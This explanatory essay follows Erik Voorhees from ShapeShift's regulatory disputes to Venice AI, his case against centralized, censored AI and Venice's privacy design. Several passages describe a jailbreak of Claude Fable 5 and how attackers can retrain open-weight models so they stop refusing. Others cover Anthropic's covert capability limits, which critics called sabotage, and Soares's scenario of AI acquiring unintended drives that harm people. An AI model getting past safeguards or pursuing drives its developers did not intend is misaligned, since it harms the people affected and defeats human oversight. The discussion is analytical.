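# Erik Voorhees, Venice AI and the case against centralized, censored AI

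## Voorhees's path from Bitcoin to Venice

Erik Voorhees is an American entrepreneur who has worked in cryptocurrency since the early years of Bitcoin, the first digital money to run without a bank or an issuing state. He founded ShapeShift, an exchange for swapping one cryptocurrency for another, and in May 2024 he launched Venice, an AI service that he sells as private and uncensored. He argues that a few AI companies, working closely with governments, are gaining the power to watch what people think and to steer it. Much of this argument comes from an older one about money. Voorhees first ran a company on such ideas at ShapeShift, and several of its disputes have recurred with Venice.

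### Language models and refusals

A language model is a computer program that continues text using billions of numerical settings called parameters. Its developer sets the parameters by having the program predict the next fragment of text across a very large body of writing and adjusting them after each error. Running the finished model to answer a user's prompt is called inference.

After this training, a model will continue almost any text, including a request for bomb-making instructions. To make it refuse, a company trains it further, either on examples in which the right answer is to decline or by rewarding it for declining. The company can also put standing instructions, called the system prompt, before each user's message, and run separate programs that check prompts and answers and block some of them. These methods are together called safety filtering.

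Whoever holds a model's parameters can change its filtering. In centralized AI, one company controls the model, the servers, the rules of use and the records. OpenAI, for example, keeps the main models behind ChatGPT on servers it controls, sets the terms of use and can record what users ask. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the parameters, so anyone with the hardware can run the model privately or train it further until it rarely refuses requests. Sellers call the result "uncensored", although it still carries any slant from its training text.

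### Satoshi Dice and the first SEC case

In 2012 Voorhees co-owned two small Bitcoin businesses. Satoshi Dice took bets and paid winnings in bitcoins, and FeedZeBirds promised bitcoins to Twitter users who forwarded its advertisements. He offered the public shares in both over the internet in exchange for bitcoins. He did not register either offering with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), although securities law required it.

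According to the SEC (2014), FeedZeBirds raised 2,600 bitcoins in May 2012, and Satoshi Dice raised 50,600 between August 2012 and February 2013, worth about $722,659 at the time. In July 2013 Satoshi Dice bought its shares back for 45,500 bitcoins, which were worth about $3.8 million because bitcoin's price had risen.

The SEC objected to the missing registration, not to any loss to investors. Voorhees settled in June 2014 without admitting or denying the findings. He gave up $15,843.98 in profits, paid a $35,000 penalty and agreed that for five years he would not take part in unregistered sales of securities in exchange for virtual currency. In late 2018, while that agreement was still in force, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the SEC was looking into another company's $50 million cryptocurrency sale. According to the American Bankruptcy Institute's *Firm Tied to Cryptocurrency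 Entrepreneur Faces SEC Investigation*, people familiar with the inquiry said it also covered whether Voorhees had broken the law by getting involved, though no charge was reported.

### An exchange without accounts

ShapeShift opened in 2014, incorporated in Switzerland and headquartered in Denver. According to the US Treasury's sanctions office, OFAC (2025), users specified which coin they were trading and which they wanted, and gave a wallet address, which is roughly like an account number. Once a user's coins arrived, ShapeShift sent back the equivalent in the other coin from its own stock, at the market rate plus a margin. At its peak, the company made as many as 20,000 such trades a day.

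ShapeShift asked for no personal information, Castor recalls in *Blockchain analytics firm CipherBlade steps in to launder ShapeShift’s image*. Neither a thief who broke into its systems nor a police officer with a warrant would have found a list of customers' names. The company did hold some users' IP addresses, the network addresses that give a computer's rough location, and these later counted against it.

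Voorhees was ready to lose business to keep the design. When New York State introduced a license for cryptocurrency firms in 2015, ShapeShift left the state, according to the crypto critic David Gerard in *ShapeShift and CipherBlade*. The company relented in 2018. It announced in September that customers would soon need to log in, and in October it began to check their identities.

### The 2018 money-laundering report

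On September 28, 2018, between the announcement and the first checks, Justin Scheck and Shane Shifflett published an investigation of cryptocurrency laundering in the *Wall Street Journal*. They used computer programs to follow money from more than 2,500 suspected frauds, hacks, blackmail schemes and other alleged crimes through the public transaction records of Bitcoin and Ethereum, and traced about $90 million into 46 exchanges. According to The Block's summary, *WSJ investigates ShapeShift's role in cryptocurrency money laundering*, roughly $9 million of it passed through ShapeShift, more than through any other US-based exchange.

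Voorhees replied within days in a blog post. He said the reporters had worked with his company for five months under false pretenses and, as CoinGeek quoted him, had attributed large sums to ShapeShift because they did not understand how its platform worked. Crowdfund Insider's *Erik Voorhees, CEO of ShapeShift, Defends Against Money Laundering Accusations* lists his more specific points. He said the $9 million, even if correct, would be 0.15% of ShapeShift's volume in the period, and that the company had helped with more than 30 investigations in 13 countries. He also said it blacklisted suspicious wallets and traced suspect coins with forensic software, which he thought more effective than asking people for a name and address. "We block entire countries on the sanctions lists," he added.

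In March 2019 CipherBlade, an analytics firm less than a year old, redid the count at ShapeShift's request and, it said, without payment. It found just under $3 million. CoinDesk's *WSJ's ShapeShift Exposé Overstated Money Laundering by $6 Million, Analysis Says* attributes the gap mainly to what each side counted. CipherBlade counted individual coins and said the *Journal* had counted whole wallets. For a wallet holding $100 in stolen coins and $300 in clean ones, the first method gives $100 and the second gives $400. Even so, CipherBlade's co-founder Richard Sanders conceded that around $3 million "isn't a great look for ShapeShift".

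Voorhees was very likely right that traceable criminal money made up a small part of his business, but the 0.15% figure is hard to check. It implies total trading of about $6 billion, which would take more than sixteen years at the $30.3 million a month that CoinDesk, citing a tweet by Voorhees, reported for ShapeShift in 2017. The monthly figure is probably the wrong one. OFAC later examined 17,183 ShapeShift trades with an average value of about $730, and 20,000 trades of that size in a single day would total nearly $15 million. Even at the lower reported volume, $9 million is little over 1% of two years' trading.

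Pawel Kuskowski, who ran the analytics firm Coinfirm, described another problem to CoinDesk. ShapeShift had not known who its customers were until October 2018, so any total was partly guesswork: "If you don't know the underlying clients, how do you know?" Gerard accepted that ShapeShift did not knowingly help criminals and that it removed those it caught, including the hackers behind the WannaCry attack. But he argued that a firm handling real money must be able to show that it is honest, and that a low estimate from a friendly analyst does not do that. Voorhees said the public blockchain, where anyone can follow the coins, vindicated ShapeShift, but the blockchain does not show who sent them. Venice promises to keep no prompts, and there is no public ledger of them, so outsiders have even less data for measuring misuse there.

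Voorhees's remark about sanctions has held up worst. In September 2025 ShapeShift agreed to pay $750,000 to settle with OFAC over $12.57 million in trades with users in Cuba, Iran, Sudan and Syria. About 98% of the trades involved Iran. They ran from December 2016 to October 9, 2018, about the time Voorhees wrote that his company blocked whole countries. OFAC found that ShapeShift had no program in that period for screening out users in sanctioned countries, which is hard to reconcile with his statement. The company held IP addresses that could have identified some of those users, but it adopted a screening program only after receiving a subpoena. OFAC objected to where the users were rather than what they did with their coins. It classed the apparent violations as non-egregious and gave the company credit for cooperating.

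### Leaving the middle

By the time of that settlement, ShapeShift had long since stopped operating as an exchange. In January 2021 it stopped trading its own crypto holdings with customers, and in July it announced that it would wind down the corporation. Its software passed to what the crypto industry calls a decentralized autonomous organization, in which holders of the FOX token vote on what to do next.

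In March 2024 the SEC (2024) charged ShapeShift with having acted as an unregistered securities dealer, arguing that some of the 79 or more coins it had traded were securities. ShapeShift paid $275,000, again without admitting or denying the findings. Two SEC commissioners dissented and, as Law360 (2024) reported, accused their colleagues of deliberately pursuing an arbitrary and opaque policy toward crypto. Voorhees's complaint about his regulators therefore had some support inside the agency.

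### The separation of money and state

All of this rests on what Voorhees calls the separation of money and state, a phrase modeled on the separation of church and state. A government that controls money, or the banks that move it, can decide who may pay whom. Bitcoin offered money that no state issues and payments that no bank has to approve. On this view, an exchange that screens its customers for the government gives the government back the control that Bitcoin had taken away.

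Voorhees put the case most sharply in October 2022, in a public debate with Sam Bankman-Fried, whose exchange FTX collapsed a few weeks later. Bankman-Fried had proposed that the industry cooperate with OFAC and restrict who could use certain trading platforms. Voorhees replied that crypto would be embracing tyranny if it submitted to OFAC. *Sam Bankman-Fried, Erik Voorhees and the battle for crypto's soul* (Roberts, 2022) recounts that he objected to sanctions on a whole country's population and asked why people should not be free to send money to the women of Iran. He objected even more to putting permission checks on systems like Uniswap, a trading program designed to run by itself on a blockchain. Bankman-Fried said that he did not endorse the sanctions regime and was only acknowledging existing law.

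Voorhees's argument fits Uniswap better than it fit ShapeShift. ShapeShift had an office and a staff and was the counterparty to every trade, so authorities could enforce the law against it, as they can against Venice.

### Venice

Voorhees launched Venice on May 10, 2024, two months after the second SEC settlement. Beluga, a crypto publication, connects the company to his earlier beliefs about money through an essay he published that month, "The Separation of Mind and State". Teana Baker-Taylor, who joined as chief operating officer from the stablecoin issuer Circle, likewise extended an argument about money to thought. In The Block's *ShapeShift founder Erik Voorhees launches generative AI platform Venice* (2024), she said that policymakers already oversee how people spend their money, and that thoughts must not be "the next thing governments govern or companies monetize".

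The company then had six employees and one investor, Voorhees himself, who said it needed no outside money. He also said Venice was not a crypto app, although it accepted blockchain payments and gave free premium accounts to holders of MOR. MOR is the token of Morpheus, a decentralized AI network that Venice planned to use.

Accounts of who founded Venice have shifted. The launch coverage in The Block gave Baker-Taylor her operating title and did not mention Jesse Proudman, who had earlier sold his cloud company, Blue Box Group, to IBM. In mid-2026, Christopher's *Venice's Plan to Take on OpenAI* described Proudman as chief technology officer. On July 1, 2026, SiliconANGLE's *Venice raises $65M at $1B valuation for private, uncensored AI* also called him co-founder and president, and said he and Voorhees had founded the company in 2024.

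That day Venice announced its first outside capital, a $65 million round led by the crypto investment firm Dragonfly, with Coinbase Ventures and F-Prime among the other investors. The company valued its equity at $1 billion. The investors received 8.98% of the shares, along with a grant of Venice's VVV tokens and the right to buy more, according to The Block's *Venice AI raises $65 million Series A at $1 billion equity valuation* (2026). At $65 million for 8.98%, the whole company would be worth about $724 million, and less once some of the money is counted as payment for the tokens, so the $1 billion is best read as the company's own figure.

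Voorhees told The Block that he wants Venice to serve "at least a few hundred million people and several billion AI agents". Venice plans to spend much of the money on hardware. It has rented its processors until now and plans to build its first data center. The Defiant's *Venice Raises $65M Series A at $1B Valuation Led by Dragonfly* reports that this will secure capacity and raise margins. The staff had grown to about 45, from roughly 15 a year before.

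Venice says it became profitable in the first quarter of 2026. The Block puts its annualized revenue at more than $70 million, a figure also supplied by Venice and calculated by projecting recent income over a full year.

The user counts need more care. Venice said it "hit 3 million users" in April 2026, without defining "user". In July, SiliconANGLE reported more than 3.5 million registered users, meaning people who have ever opened an account. Beluga puts Venice's registered users at only a little over 2 million for April, with about 50,000 people active on a given day, but it is a weak source and does not say where its numbers come from. If the daily figure is anywhere near right, only a few in every hundred account holders use Venice on a given day. Revenue of $70 million a year would then be about $1,400 per daily user. Either developers who pay to build on Venice's models bring in a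 large part of that revenue, or the daily count is too low.

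## The argument that centralized AI threatens free thought

In his May 2024 essay "The Separation of Mind and State", Voorhees explained why he built Venice. Axios (2024) reported that he connected the separation of church and state to a new separation between the state and AI. He also attacked the refusals of the leading AI apps, which he called creepy and paternalistic, and asked whether users were "interacting with AI, or with a multi-billion dollar bias simulator".

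In April 2025 he gave a longer account in written answers to Chris (2025), in *Brainstorm, Summarize Documents, Research, Write, and Edit Your Text in Seconds*. He said that church and state separated over several centuries, and that people now regard their separation as essential to religious liberty. In the 1990s the cypherpunks, programmers who wanted to defend privacy with cryptography, tried to separate language from the state through encryption, and Bitcoin's pioneers later tried to do the same for money. Voorhees concludes from these cases that no particular group should monopolize an institution that society depends on. He thinks machine intelligence is becoming such an institution.

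### The argument in steps

Laid out in order, his argument has five premises and a conclusion:

1. People increasingly think with the help of AI.
2. A few companies control the AI that most people use.
3. Governments can press those companies to watch users, change answers or cut off access.
4. Whoever controls the AI that people think with therefore gains control over what they think.
5. Nobody should have that control, just as nobody should have a monopoly over religion, speech or money.
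6. So people need open AI that they can use without anyone's permission.

The argument depends mostly on the step from controlling AI to controlling thought, which Voorhees supports least. Someone who asks a chatbot to explain a tax form has not given up control of their thinking, and even a slanted model competes with newspapers, friends and other models. In the interview, Voorhees relies on historical comparisons and offers no measurement of how far AI changes its users' opinions. It is easier to accept the weaker claim that a system hundreds of millions of people consult could change what many of them read and believe without controlling any one of them. That would be reason enough to care who runs it.

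Voorhees's colleagues and investors make related arguments. Baker-Taylor (2024), in *The Future of AI*, a short talk at an Ethereum conference, warned that a few companies could become "the arbiter of truth". She described open, uncensored and decentralized AI as impervious to ideology. That goes too far, because a model keeps the slant of its training text no matter who runs it. Archetype's *Self-Sovereign Intelligence*, an investor's announcement, reports Voorhees's premise that machine intelligence is too important for any company to monopolize. It adds a history of computing in which the personal computer broke IBM's hold, the web got around Microsoft, and smartphones weakened the phone carriers. These examples partly undercut the urgency of his case, since large companies selling closed products brought about much of that change.

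### Regulation and inevitability

An interviewer named Chris asked Voorhees how Venice balances free speech with ethical use. Voorhees rejected the question because it assumed that a central authority could find the right middle ground. He said that speech with a machine "cannot be unethical, because there is no victim". When Chris mentioned unchecked misinformation, Voorhees replied, "checked by whom?" He thinks truth comes from ideas competing freely. On the Watchman Privacy podcast, he and the host also discussed why regulating AI might have unintended side effects.

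He had made a similar argument about crypto in his 2022 debate with Sam Bankman-Fried. Their quarrel began on social media, as Roberts reported, and moved about a week later to the crypto podcast Bankless. Bankman-Fried meant his proposals as voluntary industry standards while Congress debated a consumer-protection bill. According to The Defiant's *SBF Defends Regulation Proposals in Two-Hour Debate*, he argued that regulation was coming and that the industry had to know what it was willing to sacrifice. Bankless' *The Most Important Debate in Crypto* judged that the two men fundamentally agreed on what decentralized finance (financial services that run as programs on a blockchain) should be. They disagreed about whether to make concessions in advance. The episode page lists a segment in which each man made the strongest case he could for the other's position.

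Voorhees made the case for Venice on other podcasts. In May 2024 he and Baker-Taylor said on Unchained that companies might censor their models to please the Chinese government and keep access to the country's market. They also discussed how governments could manipulate information through AI. In October they recorded an episode that The Block published as *It doesn’t matter if AI scares you, it’s inevitable* (2024). The episode page doesn't attribute that line to either of them, but it fits the end of Voorhees's 2025 interview, where he compared people who fear AI to tribes that feared fire and "froze in darkness".

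If AI is inevitable, the remaining question is who will control it, and Voorhees has an answer to that. But each developer can still decide whether to release its models openly, and Anthropic and OpenAI don't publish the parameters of their best ones. A government could also forbid publication, although it would have trouble enforcing the ban abroad. The case for open release therefore depends on its benefits and dangers.

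### The shutdown of June 2026

Two years after the essay, the US government gave Voorhees his best example. On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the first publicly available model in a class that Anthropic considered capable enough at finding and exploiting software flaws to need special safeguards. Three days later, the government sent the company an export-control directive. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the directive barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees.

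Anthropic disabled both models for all customers, including Americans, to ensure it complied. Its other models kept running. The government's letter gave no details of the security concern, but Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a technique for getting past a model's safeguards. It said the technique had turned up only a few minor software flaws, all already known, and that other public models could find them too. Galaxy (2026), a crypto investment firm, told its clients that the government disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was.

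The Commerce Department lifted the controls on June 30, and Anthropic said Fable 5 would return worldwide the next day. Under the conditions listed in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, cooperate with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity to it. The department can reimpose the restrictions if Anthropic breaks its commitments or circumstances change.

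These events strongly support the premise that governments can pressure AI companies. A June 2 executive order set up a voluntary system for showing powerful models to the government before release, and stated that it created no licensing requirement. Ten days later, officials used a different power to cut off users' access to a commercial product within hours. Some European lawmakers called this ability a "kill switch" and said the European Union needed its own AI.

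The shutdown is weaker evidence of control over thought. The government was reportedly worried about hacking, nobody accused it of trying to suppress an opinion, and customers could still use Anthropic's other models. Illia Polosukhin, co-founder of the crypto network NEAR, told The Defiant that blocking a model is "trying to police the thought". That overstates what happened, but he made a better point when he said the government had shown it could ban any American internet product on a whim.

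The conditions for lifting the order come closer to what Voorhees fears. Anthropic had already begun to keep Fable customers' data for 30 days to study jailbreaks and stop attacks. It now also had to report malicious activity to the government, which meant agreeing to pass on some information about its users. Malicious activity is a much narrower category than unwelcome opinion, but users have to trust the company and the government not to broaden it.

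Voorhees reacted to a different danger, that AI platforms might now have to check their users' citizenship. When someone wrote about this possibility, he answered, "There's a reason we built Venice." He was applying to AI his old objection to identity checks at ShapeShift. Dean Ball, a former White House official, also expected that users would have to prove citizenship, but the reason for such checks largely went away when the government lifted the order.

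Venice stood to gain from the alarm. The Block's *Venice and Morpheus tokens climb as US ban on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reported that the company's VVV token rose about 14% in a day. It also noted that the open models on Venice tested as less powerful than Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order did not restrict the open models, but a customer who needed Fable 5 for difficult work could not get the same quality from them.

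### Company refusals and state censorship

The title of Voorhees's essay refers to the state, but many of the refusals he complains about are companies' own decisions. In their Unchained interview, he and Baker-Taylor gave the example of an AI refusing to create images of white people. Google's Gemini had done this in early 2024, even when users asked for historical figures, and Google apologized after users spread examples online. In a Time essay that year, Jacob Mchangama and Jules White wrote that Google had probably been trying to correct stereotypes in its training data.

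A government that censors can fine or imprison people, and they cannot easily leave its territory, whereas customers of a company that declines to answer can ask elsewhere. Voorhees draws a comparison with religion, where the separation of church and state stops a government from imposing a church on its citizens but still lets churches have doctrines. By the same reasoning, a separation of mind and state would forbid governments to dictate what models say but would leave Google free to build a cautious one. To object to the cautious model as well, Voorhees has to rely on his broader rule against any group's monopoly over intelligence and show that such a monopoly exists.

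A good reply on Voorhees's behalf is that if a handful of companies adopt similar rules, their customers have nowhere else to go, and the rules can work much like a law. Mchangama and White, who were not defending Venice, also thought the stakes in the companies' choice of safeguards went far beyond the quarrel over Gemini.

Customers also cannot leave over a restriction they do not know about. Anthropic released Fable 5 with covert limits on some of the model's capabilities. AI researchers and developers accused the company of "secret sabotage", and it had backed down by June 10, according to *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026). No government was involved. The quick reversal suggests that criticism can restrain a company once people learn what it has done. The episode also gives Voorhees a fair argument for models that outsiders can inspect and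 test.

### Rival companies

Competition weakens the premise that a few companies control AI. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic compete for customers, and a user refused by one model can often get an answer from another. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI also publish cheaper open models. *Anthropic’s Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI* (Gordon, 2026) reported that the shutdown might greatly increase use of these models.

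Competition between AI companies protects users better against one company's slant than against a government. In the same month as the Anthropic order, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at the US government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said publicly that he did not think the process was optimal, but OpenAI complied. An American customer who had switched from Anthropic to OpenAI would still have been subject to the same government's decisions.

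Rivals can have a reason to encourage such pressure. Galaxy cited reports that Amazon, which has invested in Anthropic but arguably also competes with it, may have found the jailbreak and urged the government to act. The reports did not establish what Amazon had done. Galaxy also pointed out that under the June 2 order, companies may help choose which "trusted partners" see new models early. A company in that position could gain from calling a competitor's model dangerous.

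Using a Chinese model avoids direct US government control, but the model's developer is subject to the Chinese government. Voorhees and Baker-Taylor's worry about companies pleasing the Chinese government applies at least as much to companies based in China. Outsiders can retrain an open-weight model, but they first have to notice what the original training put into it. Someone who doesn't want to depend on any single government would do better to compare models from several countries than to trust one because it is open.

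### Open release cannot be undone

Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 in an evening because customers reached the model through servers it controlled. Galaxy told its clients that the simplest protection against such a shutdown was to run an open-weight model on their own machines. That would "remove the off switch" without requiring crypto or a Venice account.

The same ability to shut off a model is also useful for safety. Suppose a developer publishes a model for download, and a month later someone discovers that it can break into hospital software. The developer can delete the download page, but it cannot stop people from using the copies they already have, repair the safeguards on those copies or see who is using them. If the model were closed, the developer could cut off access, repair the safeguards and see who was using it.

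Anthropic's plan for Fable 5 relied on having that control. The company thought someone would probably find a universal jailbreak, one that gets past its safeguards very broadly. It therefore tried to make jailbreaks narrow or expensive while monitoring use, so that it could detect attacks and shut them down. None of this would work once the parameters were public. Attackers could train the refusals out of their own copies without needing a jailbreak, and Anthropic would not be monitoring their use.

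Some crypto projects want to make models even harder to recall. Galaxy describes a design by Pluralis in which participants train a model together but none of them ever holds the complete parameters, so nobody can alter or revoke the model afterwards. Galaxy counts this as a protection for users. It does protect them against an overbearing government, but it would also stop anyone from withdrawing a model that turned out to be dangerous. That risk is small for now, since Pluralis was training a model of 8 billion parameters and such networks remain far behind the leading labs.

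Voorhees responds to worries about misuse by arguing that creating content harms nobody. He told Chris that a bad actor may later do harm with the content, but that this no more justifies limiting speech with a machine than limiting speech with a pencil. This is a strong defense of essays, fiction and offensive opinions, but a much weaker one of a working cyberattack. Unlike a pencil, a capable model can supply attack code that its user could never have written.

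The comparison also leaves out AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf. In the same interview, Voorhees looked forward to agents that would handle billing disputes and manage people's communications. The actions of such agents can harm people, and his rule about speech with a machine does not cover those actions.

Voorhees's argument is stronger on the question of who would have the power to shut models down. If Anthropic's account is right, the government withdrew a widely used product over a minor finding about an ability that other public models share and that security teams use every day for defense. Anthropic still thinks the government should be able to block unsafe releases, through a transparent and fair statutory process based on technical facts. Such a process would address much of the complaint about arbitrary power. Voorhees would probably still reject it, since he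 does not accept that an authority can draw the line at all. The government would also have to finish reviewing an open-weight model before publication, because copies could not be recalled if it found a danger later.

### Existential risk

The most serious case against open release concerns existential risk, the possibility that AI will destroy humanity or permanently end its control over its own future. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute discussed this risk in Clearer Thinking's *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025). He was not replying to Voorhees, but his argument is directly relevant to Voorhees's.

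Soares holds that developers grow AI systems rather than craft them, without specifying the drives a model acquires in training. He compares this with human evolution, in which natural selection favored people who passed on their genes but left them with desires, such as a taste for sugar, that they now satisfy in ways that do nothing for reproduction. A trained AI could likewise end up with drives that its developers never intended and do not recognize. If it were also far more capable than people, it could harm them in pursuing those drives, and they might be unable to stop it.

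Voorhees's defense of free use assumes that a human makes the harmful choice. In Soares's scenario the AI makes it, so punishing bad users would not help. This argument counts against everyone building toward superhuman AI, including large labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic, whose systems would get there first, so it is no reason to trust them with the technology. But a dangerous model would be easier to halt while a few companies held all the copies. Today's open models are not powerful enough to bring about what Soares describes, so his objection is to publishing much stronger ones.

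Voorhees does not appear to have answered Soares's argument. Speaking to Chris about people concerned about safety at the expense of free speech, he said, "we don't care to address them." In March 2026 he was a guest on *The Chopping Block*, a podcast whose hosts included two partners at Dragonfly, which later became Venice's lead investor. Unchained lists among the episode's topics why "AI alignment", the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, is "a philosophical dead end", but does not identify who argued this. The nearest thing to a reply in Voorhees's own words is his warning that central authorities would become even more entrenched if they controlled AI agents. That warning is about what powerful people would do with obedient AI, so it does not address Soares's argument, which is about AI that does not obey.

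## How Venice handles prompts and sells access

Voorhees also objects to the records that centralized AI companies keep. According to Venice, nearly all AI services store prompts and answers on central servers and can share them with third parties "ranging from ad networks to governments". Even a company that wants to protect this data may lose it in a breach. Venice concludes that the only reasonable protection is not to collect it.

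### What has happened to stored chats

The best support for this argument comes from a copyright case. The *New York Times* sued OpenAI in late 2023, and in May 2025 a judge ordered the company to preserve its chat logs so that the newspaper could look for evidence in them. OpenAI normally erases a chat within 30 days of a user deleting it, but the order required it to keep deleted chats too. OpenAI said in *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) that the order covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT, as well as most developers who send prompts through its API, the interface for other companies' software.

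OpenAI called the order an overreach and appealed. Its duty to keep new chats ended on September 26, 2025, with some exceptions, according to Engadget's *OpenAI no longer has to preserve all of its ChatGPT data*. A month later, OpenAI was still holding some data from April to September because the newspaper still demanded it. In January 2026, a federal court upheld orders that OpenAI produce 20 million ChatGPT logs with identifying details removed, according to National Law Review's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026). Removing the name from a log does not always hide who wrote it, since people tell chatbots about their jobs, illnesses and families.

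The preservation order forced OpenAI to keep these chats against its wishes, which is the risk Venice warns about. But it did not affect business customers with a "zero data retention" agreement, because OpenAI had never stored their prompts. A centralized company can therefore offer this protection too, though OpenAI offers it to some business customers, while Venice promises all its users that it will not store their chats.

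A California resident who had asked ChatGPT about health and money filed a lawsuit over advertising on May 13, 2026. The plaintiff alleges that tracking code on ChatGPT's website sent conversation topics, email addresses and other identifiers to Meta and Google, PPC Land reported. On the same day, another plaintiff withdrew a similar suit but kept the right to file it again. p4sc4l pointed out in *When a user communicated with ChatGPT* that such a case depends on proving that the trackers passed on the content of prompts, or something meaningful drawn from it, and not just ordinary website statistics. The allegation alone is weak evidence for Venice's argument.

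A dispute in September 2026 raised the possibility of an AI company learning from its customers' unpublished work. OpenAI had announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had been using OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, while working on closely related equations. OpenAI said in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) that it had accessed no specific user data to solve the problem. It thought it unlikely, but could not rule out, that de-identified data from Buckmaster and his co-author's use of its products had helped improve its models. In a later, firmer statement quoted by Smithsonian Magazine, OpenAI said it was "impossible" for Buckmaster's Codex prompts from the last two months to have influenced the system in any way.

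The denial may well be true, but Buckmaster cannot check it because OpenAI controls the records and the training data. A company's promise not to log prompts has the same weakness unless an outsider can verify it.

### From the browser to the GPU and back

When a Venice user submits a prompt, the browser sends it over an encrypted connection to Venice's proxy, a server that relays it to a graphics processor (GPU) running the model. The answer comes back by the same route. Venice says it stores neither the prompt nor the answer. The browser keeps an encrypted chat history on the user's device, so, as Bankless noted, users who log in from another device will not see their old chats.

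The encrypted connections protect the text from outsiders while it travels, but not from the computers at each end. In Venice's ordinary modes, both the proxy and the GPU handle readable text, which the GPU needs to compute an answer. NEAR AI, Venice's partner on its encrypted modes, warned that prompts can pass through logging and monitoring systems on the way and that users have to assume the provider is behaving correctly.

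Venice's *Privacy*, a page of its technical documentation, describes four modes. The user gets one or another depending on the model:

| Mode | Who can read the prompt | Main protection |
|---|---|---|
| Anonymous | Venice's proxy and the model's provider | Venice withholds the user's identity from the provider |
| Private | Venice's proxy and the GPU operator | Contracts that forbid keeping the text |
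| Trusted execution environment (TEE) | Venice's proxy and the software in the sealed area | Hardware that shuts out the machine's operator |
| End-to-end encrypted (E2EE) | The software in the sealed area | Encryption on the user's device, plus the same hardware |

The anonymous mode gives access to closed models, such as OpenAI's and Anthropic's. Venice does not tell the provider who sent a prompt, but the provider can read the prompt and may keep it. A user who pastes in a signed contract still reveals their identity to the provider. An order like the one against OpenAI would also apply to prompts sent through a reseller, unless the reseller had its own zero-retention agreement.

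In the private mode, open-weight models run on GPUs whose operators have agreed not to keep the text. OpenAI makes much the same promise to its zero-retention customers. In *no bs answer, please*, a post on Venice's feedback board, a user complained that the help pages did not explain who ran the machines for open models such as GLM and Kimi. The Block reported that Venice hosts open models itself and relies on leased GPUs.

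Voorhees has acknowledged how hard it is to go beyond promising privacy. According to Unchained's summary, his March 2026 appearance on *The Chopping Block* covered how "provable privacy" is "a Sisyphean technical challenge", meaning one that never ends. That same month, Venice introduced the two modes that use a trusted execution environment, or enclave. At a public talk with Voorhees that week, the company's head of communications spoke of AI that "doesn't or can't spy on its users", according to the transcript in AlphaGrowth's *Venice Verifiable Privacy* (2026). In the private mode, users rely on a promise from Venice and its suppliers not to spy on them, whereas Venice is trying to show that spying is impossible in the end-to-end encrypted mode.

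That mode does not support web search, memory or other features that need readable text outside the enclave. It works with only certain models, and The Block reports that users need a paid subscription.

None of the modes hides everything about the user. Venice may still process account or wallet identifiers, IP addresses, device information, the time of each request, the model used and the length of the text. If Venice kept those records, someone with a subpoena could learn who used the service and when, even without seeing any prompts. OFAC had already used IP addresses as evidence in its case against ShapeShift.

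### What outsiders have been able to verify

Juraj Bednar, a programmer who wrote a tool for using Venice's encrypted mode, checked how far the mode's protection goes. His *Hardware attestation for end-to-end encrypted AI inference* (2026) explains that an enclave creates two keys when it starts. Anyone can use the public key to encrypt a message to the enclave, but only the private key, which never leaves the enclave, can decrypt it. The processor signs an attestation, a statement containing the public key and a fingerprint of the code inside the enclave. The user's software checks the signature against certificates from Intel, the processor's maker, and then encrypts the prompt, so Venice relays text it cannot read.

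The first enclave decrypts the prompt but does not run the model. It forwards the prompt to a second machine, which sends it to a GPU. The user's software cannot request an attestation from the second machine directly, so code in the first enclave requests one. Bednar verified the chain of attestations as far as the second machine.

He also found several gaps. The first enclave's startup program can install a key that gives its holder full administrator access, and the attestation does not reveal whether it has. The attestations do not cover the software on the GPU machine, and that software could log prompts. If the GPU machine fails its check, the first enclave records the failure and sends the prompt anyway. A user can ask for the prompt to be stopped instead, but Venice's API rejects the request.

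In a shorter summary signed Juraj (2026), he concluded that Venice itself cannot read prompts in this mode. Phala, the company operating the enclaves he examined, could read prompts if someone had installed an administrator key or if the GPU software kept logs. He reported no sign that anyone had done so. His check took a few days and is less thorough than a full professional audit, but it gives users more evidence than Venice's word alone.

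Outsiders could not check some of Venice's encrypted models. Andrew Miller's *Is private inference real yet?*, a public dashboard that tests such services daily, listed four encrypted Venice models in May 2026. One, which ran on NEAR's machines, passed the dashboard's overall automated test. Two timed out, and the model that Venice sells as uncensored had no attestation available. Without an attestation, users have to rely on a promise that their prompts are private, although a timeout does not mean that anyone can read them.

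Larger companies have also had trouble with enclaves. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes a security audit of an AI feature that Meta built to process WhatsApp messages in enclaves. The auditors found several flaws that compromised the feature's privacy, and Meta fixed them all before the feature launched. Bednar, by contrast, published his findings about Venice five months after its encrypted modes went on sale.

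The encrypted mode, Venice's strongest protection, also currently works poorly for AI agents, though Voorhees wants Venice to serve billions of them. Agents need to call other programs, such as a search engine or a code editor. Venice's API cannot encrypt the details of these calls, so Bednar's tool has to work them out from the model's written answer, and it tends to fail after a few exchanges. NEAR AI argues that privacy is especially important for agents because they may handle passwords and act on a person's behalf.

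### VVV and access by share

Customers can use Venice without owning its tokens. Forster and Koh (2026) list subscriptions at $18, $68 and $200 in *Venice*, an analysis published by the crypto investment firm Spartan Group. Developers can buy API credit. Venice also sells access through two tokens.

Venice launched its VVV token on January 27, 2025, on Base, a blockchain network developed by Coinbase. The token's market value rose from $20 million to $1 billion that day, cryptonewz (2025) reported. The price then fell by as much as half amid allegations of insider trading. Two contributors to Aerodrome Finance, a trading platform and Venice's launch partner, had bought a large amount of VVV shortly after it became available.

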